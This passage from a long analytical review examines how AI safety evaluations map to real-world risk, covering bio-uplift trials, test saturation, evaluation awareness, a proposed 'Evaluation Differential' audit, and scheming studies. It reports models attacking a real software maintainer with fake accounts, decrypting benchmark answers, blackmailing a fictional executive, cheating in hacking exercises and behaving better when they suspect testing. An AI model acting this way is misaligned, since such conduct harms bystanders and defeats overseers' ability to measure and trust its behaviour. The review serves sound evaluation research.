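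The rest of the data suggests that the models helped a little. In cell culture, 69% of people with a model succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. In a statistical analysis that pooled all the tasks, they were an estimated 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. But the two results don't conflict, and neither shows that AI makes no difference in the lab.

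*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) looked at why the models hadn't helped more. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA by reading sequences on a computer, then join them by hand. In the original study, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested any materials asked for the right ones. Only 12 finished the task, so the manual work seemed to have stopped the others.

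But many people had requested several extra pieces along with the right ones. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 who could still have succeeded, 12 did, which is 41% rather than the 21% the first coding implies. Some of those who chose wrongly might have failed in the lab anyway. But bad advice from the models explains part of the null result, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The reanalysis is one more reason to take seriously *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, in which Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak had warned biosecurity specialists the month before against relying on attackers' lack of laboratory experience.

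### Large effects on a screen, and a stricter rule

Models have helped novices a lot when the work is entirely digital. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had an expert baseline. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, interprets the contrast with the laboratory trial as a sign that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

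Zhang also found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. Even a study with a large positive result can therefore understate what a model can do. This hardly matters when assessing the risk from today's novices, because they are the ones who would be using the model. But people will presumably get better at using models, and could then get more of that capability out of them.

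*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest uplift studies so far. Researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an unreleased model and some with only a search engine. They decided in advance to call uplift "material" only if at least one measure of plan quality rose by 10% or more of its range and the rise was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. The same measure had to meet both conditions in two separate comparisons, one of people writing a plan from scratch and one of people improving a plan they already had.

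Only the radiological plans met the rule for material uplift. The finding for biology was "no material uplift", which readers can't interpret without knowing the rule. A real effect with an 80% chance of showing up in each of two independent comparisons has only a 64% chance of showing up in both, so a rule that requires both can miss it. The operational parts of the chemical plans improved when people revised them with the model, but not enough to count. Experts also rated 19% of the biology conversations as equal to an expert's teaching or better. "No material uplift" therefore doesn't mean "no help", and Gupta and colleagues deserve credit for publishing enough of the rule for readers to see this.

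Amazon then trained the model against the radiological misuse it had found and updated the content filters, and a repeat of the test showed no material uplift. These changes were designed to stop the model from helping, so the second result is evidence about the safeguards, and the model may still contain as much information about radiation as before.

### When models succeed at the tests meant to clear them

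A rule-out test is deliberately easier than the real threat. If a model can't answer textbook questions about viruses, it probably can't guide someone through making one. But a model that answers all the questions may or may not be able to guide anyone, so the test is no longer informative, and testers call it saturated.

OpenAI and Anthropic both reached this point with biology in 2025. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported that, after human trials, expert red teaming and several automated tests, the company could not rule out the level of uplift that requires its stricter "ASL-3" protections, and it released the model with those protections. In June, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk class for biological weapons. NTI's *Risky Business* explains that OpenAI later put ChatGPT Agent in that class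 because it believed the system might meaningfully help novices.

Both companies had lost their evidence that their models couldn't help someone make a weapon, and they chose to rely on safeguards instead. Neither claimed to have shown that its model could help. This is a large change from the situation Barnett and Thiergart described in 2024, when the worry was that companies would read too much into failed tests. Leading models now fail fewer of the tests, and the claims that still depend on failure are about much more demanding abilities.

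Anthropic, for example, distinguishes between help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and help with new ones (CB-2). In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2. It added that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That last point is more useful to readers than the verdict because it shows how close to CB-2 Anthropic thinks the model is.

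Anthropic made the same judgement about Claude Opus 5, partly by assessing that the new model posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. This is a reasonable way to save effort if the two models are alike. But if the judgement about Mythos 5 was wrong, the one about Opus 5 may be too, so the two judgements are not independent findings.

The remaining tests tend to need people. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the same judgement on Mythos 5.1 and pointed out how much that judgement depended on human-intensive evaluations. The reviewers knew of no automated CB-2 test that Anthropic had introduced since May 2026. Expert studies are slow and expensive, so a company that releases a new model every few months will be tempted to run small ones.

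A company can also discount a bad result because the test is saturated. On a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 trained to be helpful without refusing scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic noted that the test appeared saturated and used simulations. Those are fair reasons to doubt that the score reflects an ability to manipulate real people. But the use of simulations would have been an equally good reason to doubt a low score, so a company that would have accepted a low score as reassurance should explain why it doesn't treat a high one as a warning. Developers often don't explain what would have counted as evidence either way, which Zach Stein-Perlman has criticised.

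### What a good null result can establish

Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds. That is true if a bound has to be certain, but few safety claims meet that standard. Engineers load a bridge with more weight than it will normally carry, and if it holds, they infer that it will hold under ordinary traffic. Evaluators can reason similarly. If virologists with months to spend, an unrestricted model and the ability to retrain it still can't get useful help with a weapon, then a novice with the public version and a few evenings probably can't either.

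This inference is strong because the testers have more skill and better access than the people the claim is about. But the claim has to say who those people are. The evidence might support the claim that a novice using the developer's public service is unlikely to get much further than with a search engine, but it falls far short of showing that the model can't help make a weapon. Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning in principle for misuse, but they think it extremely likely that, in practice, current evaluations overlook important threats or fail to bring out what models can do. A developer could answer much of this objection by publishing what its testers tried and how often they found abilities that a colleague had hidden.

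A developer may have a few testers for a few weeks, while millions of people use the model afterwards, and some of them will find tricks that the testers missed. This is a good argument against a claim that no user will ever succeed, but a weaker one against a claim about what a typical novice can do, which is the kind a randomised trial can support.

A trial can also put an upper bound on an effect, even when it finds no significant difference. Hong and colleagues found none, but they could still say that mid-2025 models probably didn't raise success on a typical laboratory task by more than about 2.6 times. Whether that is small enough to be reassuring depends on the harm in question, so a company should decide before the trial what increase it would tolerate, then report whether the whole interval for the effect falls below that limit.

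Ruling out a large effect takes many participants when success is rare. If about 6.6% of novices succeed with or without a model, a trial needs roughly 460 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the model doesn't double the success rate. If 40% succeed either way, it needs about 50 per group. Researchers can therefore get a much tighter bound by choosing easier tasks, but easier tasks usually resemble the real threat less, which weakens the assumption that the results apply to that threat.

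None of this works for a model that might cause harm by itself. The testers then have to be better than the model at finding out what it can do, and a larger sample doesn't help if the model is sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart's pessimism is more convincing here than for misuse. Still, training a model to show its abilities should give some evidence about tasks people already know how to do.

Even a sound bound on misuse applies only to the models in the trial and the ways people used them. Hong and colleagues added new models as companies released them during the eight weeks. The last was Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, which was about six months old when they published in February 2026.

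## From behaviour in tests to behaviour in use

A model that can find a software flaw in a test can usually find one in ordinary work too. How often it misbehaves depends much more on its circumstances. A propensity evaluation measures that frequency in situations the testers have built, so the resulting rate applies to those situations. A developer needs evidence that the tests and customer use are alike in the ways that affect behaviour before it can apply the same rate to customer use.

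### What changes when real users arrive

The wording of a prompt can by itself make a large difference to how a model behaves. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's work on sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, in which scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the prompt was a question. Suppose a model is sycophantic in 10% of its replies to questions and 34% of its replies to stated opinions. A test made up only of questions would give a rate of 10%. If real prompts are half questions and half opinions, the same model would have a rate of 22% in use.

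A test can also provoke more misbehaviour than ordinary use would. In July 2026 AISI gave several models practice hacking exercises, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run. Claude Mythos 5 failed to solve the exercise by permitted means, so it looked for software that the target might download. It then submitted malicious code to a real project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, and used fake accounts to press for approval, which the maintainer never gave.

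According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. This 21% rate would be a poor estimate of how often it would do so in ordinary work. As with Zero Energy, AISI warned that the test conditions don't reflect public use. Some exercises were also faulty because their instructions put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with these instructions. Customers also give agents impossible tasks, though nobody knows how often.

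Another ordinary difference is between asking a model about an action and giving it the chance to act. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's technical report on the incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the attack using a simulator to generate the internet's replies. An agent on a long job periodically summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.

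With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs. An evaluator who had only asked the model about the attack would have concluded that it understood its limits and would keep to them.

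Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in circumstances where their answers indicated that attacking would cause harm. The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models and slight or absent in the others.

Testers can reduce all of these differences by using more realistic prompts, tools and tasks, and by observing a model's actions instead of relying on its statements. These methods work less well if the model can detect that it is being tested.

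### When a model recognises the test

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that test how well a model can do research on the web. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, while working on BrowseComp, had guessed that a question came from a benchmark because it was oddly specific, and had then worked out which benchmark. The answers were encrypted, but The Decoder reports that the model found the key in public source code and wrote a program to decrypt them. It couldn't open the encrypted file with its web tool, so it found another copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026) reports that one such episode used about 40.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), which was 38 times the median.

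The incident shows that a model can identify the test it is taking, but it hardly affects the benchmark score. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, a summary of Anthropic's account, reports 11 problems on which a team of agents got answers from benchmark materials. Most of this contamination came from ordinary leaks in papers and blog posts, and the model identified the test in only two runs. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 problems, the model still solved eight, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

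The set-up may have mattered as well. The rate of these unintended solutions was 0.87% with several agents (about 11 problems) and 0.24% with one (about three). This nearly fourfold difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because chance would produce a split at least as uneven about 6% of the time if both set-ups were equally prone to unintended solutions.

Opus 4.6 wrote down its suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic has also looked for recognition that models don't write down, using natural language autoencoders, a method of interpreting a model's internal activity. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of cases in an evaluation of destructive actions during coding. It found such signs in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

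The low figure for real conversations is a useful but imperfect check. A method that often raised false alarms should have raised them there too, but chats differ from coding tasks in many ways besides not being tests. The percentages also cover only whether the model recognised tests. Anthropic didn't measure whether it behaved differently on the same tasks when it thought they were real work.

A rough calculation shows how much a model's ability to recognise tests could affect its measured rate of misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of test runs, recognises the test in 16% of them, and behaves perfectly whenever it does. All the misbehaviour then comes from the other 84% of runs. If recognition is unrelated to whether the model would otherwise misbehave, the rate without recognition would be 5 ÷ 0.84, or about 6%. In the worst case, the model would have misbehaved in every run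 where it recognised the test, and the rate would be 5 + 16 = 21%.

There is some reason to worry about the worse figure. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Mythos Preview, an earlier model, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. This happened most in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with a lot of autonomy and discovering unethical information, where misbehaviour would be most serious. Both calculations also assume that the testers detect every case in which a model recognises a test, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

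More recent models recognise tests more often. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the change in behaviour. This criticism is fair, because a rate of 43% would not be a problem if the choices that awareness shaped had nothing to do with safety. Anthropic says it wants its models to behave consistently whether or not they think someone is testing them. A model that did this could recognise every test without making the results misleading.

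The best evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which trained models to take fewer covert actions, meaning actions an AI hides from the people it works for. The training reduced covert behaviour in tests but also made the models more aware of their situation, so the researchers intervened on the models' reasoning. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, suppressing thoughts about being tested increased covert behaviour, and introducing them reduced it. Part of the apparent improvement therefore came from the models' awareness of being tested, and might not carry over when they don't suspect a test.

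If a model behaves well mainly when it suspects it is being watched, tests will understate its misbehaviour in use, whatever its motive. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's researchers faced this difficulty with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and concluded that its conduct wasn't malicious, since people also behave better when they think someone cares. That may be right, but it doesn't help readers estimate how often the model misbehaves in use.

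The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, uses "evaluation gap" for a closely related problem, which is that current methods can give unreliable assessments of how models behave in the real world. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the report doesn't provide a way to decide which safety claims still hold once someone has documented the gap, and they propose one.

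### The Evaluation Differential

The proposal starts with a subtraction. For a particular behaviour on a particular set of tasks:

Evaluation Differential = rate in test-like contexts − rate in deployment-like contexts

A context is everything around the task, such as the system prompt, the tools, the formatting and any clue about who is asking. The differential is the rate of a behaviour in test contexts minus its rate in use, with the task kept the same. A differential of zero means the rate is the same in use as in tests. If the behaviour is harmful, a negative differential means the model does it more often in use than in tests.

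Each behaviour has its own differential, so a model could be equally truthful in both contexts but much more willing to take covert action in one. The grader also has to apply the same standard in both contexts, as it does when comparing two models.

Vishwarupe and colleagues' definition doesn't mention awareness. It covers changes in behaviour with context, whatever the reason, so a difference caused by ordinary wording counts too. This is sensible, because an auditor can measure behaviour without first determining what the model knows.

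An averaged score can't reveal the differential, which is the gap between a model's misbehaviour rates in test-like and deployment-like contexts. Suppose a test draws half its cases from each context. Model A misbehaves in every test-like case and never in the others, while model B misbehaves half the time in both. Each averages 50%, but A's differential is 100 percentage points and B's is zero. Extra runs would measure the average more precisely but still wouldn't reveal the differential.

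The proof is correct, but most real evaluations draw all their cases from test-like contexts, so they still have the gap Kaur described between the cases tested and the cases that arise in use.

The paper's main worked example concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. A model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that the rate in deployment is no more than 10%. Suppose other evidence suggests that the differential is about −20 points, because the test suppresses scheming. Rearranging the definition gives:

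rate in deployment = rate in tests − differential = 5% − (−20%) = 25%

The test result is half the permitted limit, while the rate in use is two and a half times the limit. Using the same figures, Vishwarupe and colleagues' four classes of claim would work like this:

| Class | Example | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| ED-stable | "The model schemed at least once in this test" | The claim, for the conditions tested |
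| ED-degraded | "The model schemes in 5% of real tasks" | A range or a direction, but no exact rate |
| ED-inverted | "The model schemes in no more than 10% of real tasks" | Only the claim about tests, since the rate in use is over the limit |
| ED-undetermined | Any claim about use when nobody can estimate the differential | A weakened claim, until someone gets more evidence |

The stable class also includes some upper and lower bounds. If testers know that misbehaviour is more likely under their conditions than in use, a test rate of 5% supports the claim that the rate in use is no higher than about 5%. But they have to establish whether their conditions raise or lower the rate. Switching off safeguards should raise it, an obviously artificial scenario might lower it, and a single test can involve both.

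Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit called TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation) to decide which class a claim belongs to. If a company claimed that its coding agent took covert action in no more than 10% of customers' tasks, the audit would go as follows.

1. The auditor copies the claim word for word. The auditor also records the behaviour, the scoring method, the 10% limit, the version of the model and the kind of use the claim is about.

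2. The auditor builds test-like and deployment-like versions of the tasks and lists the clues that distinguish them. Human raters try to sort the two without labels, and another model tries as well. If the auditor can't build a defensible deployment version, the claim is ED-undetermined.

3. The auditor gathers evidence that the model responds to the context. This can include differences in behaviour, remarks about being in a test, and the model's internal activity if the developer gives access.

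4. The auditor runs the same model on the deployment-like tasks and estimates the differential, with a margin of error. Removing the suspected clues one at a time then shows which of them affect the result.

5. The auditor assigns the claim to a class and publishes a restricted claim next to the original, with the reason for the change.

The restricted claim might read: "The agent acted covertly in 5% of simulated tasks, but in 25% when the tasks resembled customers' work, so this evidence doesn't support the 10% limit." An outside auditor can do much of this testing through a model's ordinary paid interface, without needing the developer to share the model's internals, as some other methods require.

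### Where the deployment rate comes from

The −20 points in the worked example is an assumption. To measure a differential, an auditor has to measure the deployment rate, and anyone who knows that rate can compare it with the limit. Vishwarupe and colleagues express the condition for an inverted claim as a differential below the test rate minus the limit, but this is the same comparison rearranged. An auditor can't use the arithmetic to discover that a claim is false, but it is a useful prompt to ask for a measurement that most published evaluations lack.

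The drop in the example may also be unrealistically large. If recognition alone lowered the rate from 25% to 5%, it must have prevented scheming in at least 20% of all runs. If recognition was equally likely in every run and always prevented scheming, the model must have recognised 80% of runs as tests. A recognition rate of 20% is well within the range Anthropic has reported for recent models, but 80% is far above it.

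Getting the deployment rate before release means constructing a deployment condition, and a model may recognise that as well. Suppose a model schemes in 25% of real tasks but only 5% of tasks it recognises as tests, and it recognises 80% of the auditor's imitation customer tasks. Its rate on the imitation would be:

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%

The auditor would estimate a differential of −4 points instead of −20 and conclude that the model was under the 10% limit. A poor imitation therefore makes the model look more consistent than it is. TRACE's human raters are only a partial safeguard because, as Vishwarupe and colleagues accept, models may detect features that people don't notice.

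Many tests have no counterpart in deployment. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the examples of competitive benchmarks and specially designed red-team scenarios. An auditor could rebuild a test of routine coding from customers' real requests, but there may be no real requests to copy for an invented story in which a model discovers that its company plans to replace it. The method is therefore likely to return "undetermined" for many of the behaviours that people worry about most. That result is justified, but the developer still won't know how often those behaviours occur in use.

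The paper also offers a normalised differential, which divides the difference by the typical spread of the scores to make behaviours comparable. For the 5% and 25% in the example, it is about −0.6, which researchers usually call a medium effect. For a harmful action whose rate rises from 0.1% in tests to 2% in use, it is only about −0.2, a small effect by the same convention, although the action has become 20 times as common. Vishwarupe and colleagues advise auditors to report the raw difference too, which is important for judging rare but severe behaviour.

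The method has not yet been tried on a live model. The paper applies it only to published reports, so it doesn't measure any differentials on matched tasks. It treats BrowseComp performance as stable evidence that the model could do web research under test conditions, and as degraded evidence of how well it would do with real users. The label "degraded" doesn't indicate how large the problem is. Anthropic's correction suggests that the leaked answers added only about a quarter of a point to the score, but other differences between benchmark questions and users' questions could matter much more.

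Vishwarupe and colleagues classify the destructive-coding evaluation as a "candidate" inversion, because Anthropic measured whether the model recognised the test but not how that recognition affected its behaviour. The OpenAI and Apollo study comes closest to what TRACE requires, since the researchers changed the model's awareness of being tested and observed the effect on its behaviour. But a test with suppressed awareness still isn't the same as deployment. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude only that the training reduced covert actions under the reported conditions, which can't by itself establish a lasting reduction in use. They name an audit with a leading AI company as the most immediate priority.

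Someone would also have to decide what counts as deployment. The developer knows most about how people use its model, but it could choose a version of ordinary use that makes its own audit easy to pass. Vishwarupe and colleagues want outsiders to be able to challenge the choice. Nobody will know whether auditors and developers could agree on a deployment condition before a release deadline until somebody tries this.

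### Why newer Claude models attacked less often

AISI and Anthropic both published analyses of the Mythos 5 incident on 23 October 2026. To see whether the behaviour was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model didn't, they classified the reasons given in its written reasoning.

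| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
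| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two zero results support different expectations about behaviour in use. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, so a more skilled model with the same inclinations might have gone further. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its instructions.

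The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 behaved far better than it did. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed, but Järviniemi and colleagues write that they "cannot confidently attribute the decrease" to better alignment, because the newer models were also much more aware of being evaluated. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it answered that it was an alignment test 45% of the time, and the newer Anthropic models gave that answer much more often.

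Anthropic says that training may have helped, and AISI says that the test can't show how much. Both could be right, because AISI doesn't claim that awareness caused the improvement.

Opus 5 attacked in 1% of runs and Mythos 5 in 60%. If awareness rather than training explains the whole difference, it must have stopped Opus 5 from attacking in 59% of all its runs. In Anthropic's audits, awareness shaped a concrete choice in 32% of Opus 5's transcripts. If that share held in AISI's exercises, awareness could account for at most 32 of the 59 percentage points, and something else would have to explain the rest.

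That is some reason to think that training helped, but the share may not hold for AISI's exercises, which could have been much easier to recognise as tests than Anthropic's audits. Both organisations could also have missed cases where a model recognised a test without saying so. The models' stated reasons are further evidence that training helped, but weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that suspects its conduct is being tested has a strong reason to write that an attack would be wrong. Training probably helped, but nobody has measured how much.

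A better experiment would suppress the newer models' awareness of being tested, as OpenAI and Apollo did, and repeat the exercises. If Opus 5.5 still refused to attack, Anthropic's explanation would look much stronger. If its attack rate rose towards 60%, most of the improvement would turn out to depend on the model recognising the test.

Awareness can also make a test overstate the danger, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack in the belief that nobody can get hurt. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. Its 32% attack rate could therefore be higher than its rate in a real exercise with real internet access. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the attacks were still outside its instructions.

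Such attacks matter even though the model correctly believed that its targets weren't real, because a model can also mistake a real person for a simulated one. In July, Mythos 5 attacked a real person after wrongly concluding that the person was part of the exercise. It often justified this conclusion with weak evidence. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files.

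Models can also mistake ordinary work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that a model showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of cases during the company's internal use. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the test as a simulation.

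## From a demonstration of misbehaviour to its likelihood

Most of the mistakes described so far make a model look safer than the evidence allows, but people also make the opposite mistake. Researchers build a scenario in which a model does something alarming, which shows that the behaviour is possible, and readers take the result as a claim about how often models behave that way.

### Anthropic's blackmail study

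The best-known example began with the system card for Claude Opus 4, which Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*. In one test, the model read emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The card reported that the model would "often attempt to blackmail the engineer".

In June 2025 Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published a fuller study of 16 models from several developers, also titled *Agentic Misalignment*. In its main scenario, a model manages email for a fictional company and has instructions to pursue a particular goal. The emails it reads show that the company is changing direction, that an executive plans to shut the model down that afternoon, and that the executive is having an affair. Nobody tells the model to blackmail anyone. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1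 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta each in 80, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79.

Anthropic said that it knew of no such case in real use. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out that Lynch and colleagues also acknowledge in their supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model. Those features should raise the rate of blackmail. But Lynch and colleagues also thought that the artificial setting might make their figures too low, and they had some evidence for this. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test.

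The study supports a fairly strong existence claim. Models from five developers blackmailed someone in this scenario without being instructed to, and they did it far too often for it to be a fluke. This refutes any claim that those models' safety training reliably prevented such behaviour.

A blackmail rate of 96% in a situation designed to bring out blackmail doesn't support a claim about how often models blackmail people. Researchers can get that rate whether such situations are common or almost unheard of.

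To estimate how often an agent misbehaves in use, someone would have to multiply the rate of misbehaviour in each kind of situation by how often that situation arises, and add the results. Suppose an agent faces something as extreme as Anthropic's scenario in one work session in a million and resorts to blackmail in 96% of those sessions, which makes about one case per million sessions. Suppose also that 1% of sessions involve a milder conflict and the agent resorts to blackmail in 0.1% of those, which adds ten cases per million. Most of the blackmail would then come from situations the study didn't test, and lowering the 96% to 50% would hardly change the total.

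Coverage differed in how much of this it kept. DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a law firm's briefing, reported that AI systems "chose harmful actions" in "simulated corporate environments", which is an accurate existence claim. It also presented the result as part of a wider pattern that included false answers given to users, but making up data in ordinary use doesn't show that a model tends to blackmail. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) mentioned the simulation and the pressure, but wrote that leading models "will choose to perform harmful actions", although even among the five models above, up to a fifth of the runs ended without blackmail.

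Analytics Vidhya's headline, *AI Will Blackmail, Snitch, Even Kill For Its Hidden Agendas*, contains no conditions. "Hidden agendas" is also wrong for the main scenario, because the researchers wrote the goal into the model's instructions. The article also claims that the models misbehaved only when they thought they were in the real world, but the 6.5% figure contradicts this.

### What scheming research has in common with ape language

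Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, argue that research on scheming has repeated mistakes psychologists made in the 1960s and 1970s when they tried to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs, and on first seeing a swan she signed "water bird". Enthusiasts took this for an invented compound, though she may have been signing for the water and then for the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results with a chimpanzee named Nim and recorded every session. The videos showed that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs, and that his famous 16-sign "sentence" was a repetitive request for an orange. After Terrace published these results, the field lost its funding.

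Summerfield and colleagues see four weaknesses in research on AI scheming: a reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and language that too freely attributes beliefs and intentions to models. Their example of an anecdote comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4. The model supposedly hired a worker through TaskRabbit, an online service for odd jobs, and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. OpenAI hasn't published the prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.

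A well-known study of sandbagging shows why controls matter. The researchers told some models to answer some questions wrongly and compared them with models told to answer correctly. The first group did worse, which could simply mean that models follow instructions. In a study of chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of its games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was hacking. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, even though bad players also make unexpected moves.

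Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about theory applies best to the blackmail study. A model with two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down, sometimes follows the wrong one. They suggest repeating such experiments with a harmless story, such as one in which a model is told to recommend one dessert and learns that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent, the original experiment showed how models handle conflicting instructions, not a desire to survive.

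The dessert experiment would be a useful control because it would help researchers explain the behaviour and predict when it will happen again. But it wouldn't make the original result harmless. A model that ignores a shutdown command because its instructions conflict is still running, and real users write careless instructions.

Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the objection that anecdotes are enough to show what a model could do in the worst case. They reply with the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out. One bad call might be cheating or a mistake, and only a pattern would show which. This is a good reply where nobody is sure what happened, as with TaskRabbit, but it has less force against the blackmail study, where the behaviour was unmistakable and appeared in most of the runs.

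Another objection is that a model's ability to scheme is dangerous even if it has no inclination to. Summerfield and colleagues agree that this is a risk, but think it is of a different order, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. Later evidence weakens this reply. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. Under the strictest set, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But some models weren't fully compliant. Eight still passed exercises by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to.

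They also concede that AI, unlike chimpanzees, improves quickly, so waiting for every possible control could make a study out of date before anyone reads it. In 2025 they still thought the field had gone too far towards speed. A year later, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, and Stokel-Walker reported the unauthorised actions that August in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. This was stronger evidence than a scenario with an invented executive, although it still came from a hacking exercise.

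Reports from ordinary users are further evidence that agents misbehave outside laboratories. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 such reports from public posts, and a language model classified 3.4% of them as severe. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many sessions they came from. The 3.4% is a share of reports, not of sessions, and people probably report problems more often when the damage is serious.

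### Nineteen studies and eight properties

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined the quality of the evidence across the field. They chose 19 influential studies relevant to eight properties that writers have linked to loss of control. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 assessments.

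Three of the paper's authors rated each assessment on construct, content and external validity, three of the kinds that Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish. They rated each kind "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and used the majority rating for each. They classed the evidence as "speculative" if any of the three ratings was "insufficient". If at least two were "reasonable" and none was "insufficient", they classed the property as "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on whether the result counted for or against it. Otherwise they classed it as "weakly" plausible or implausible. Uuk and colleagues then combined the assessments for each property.

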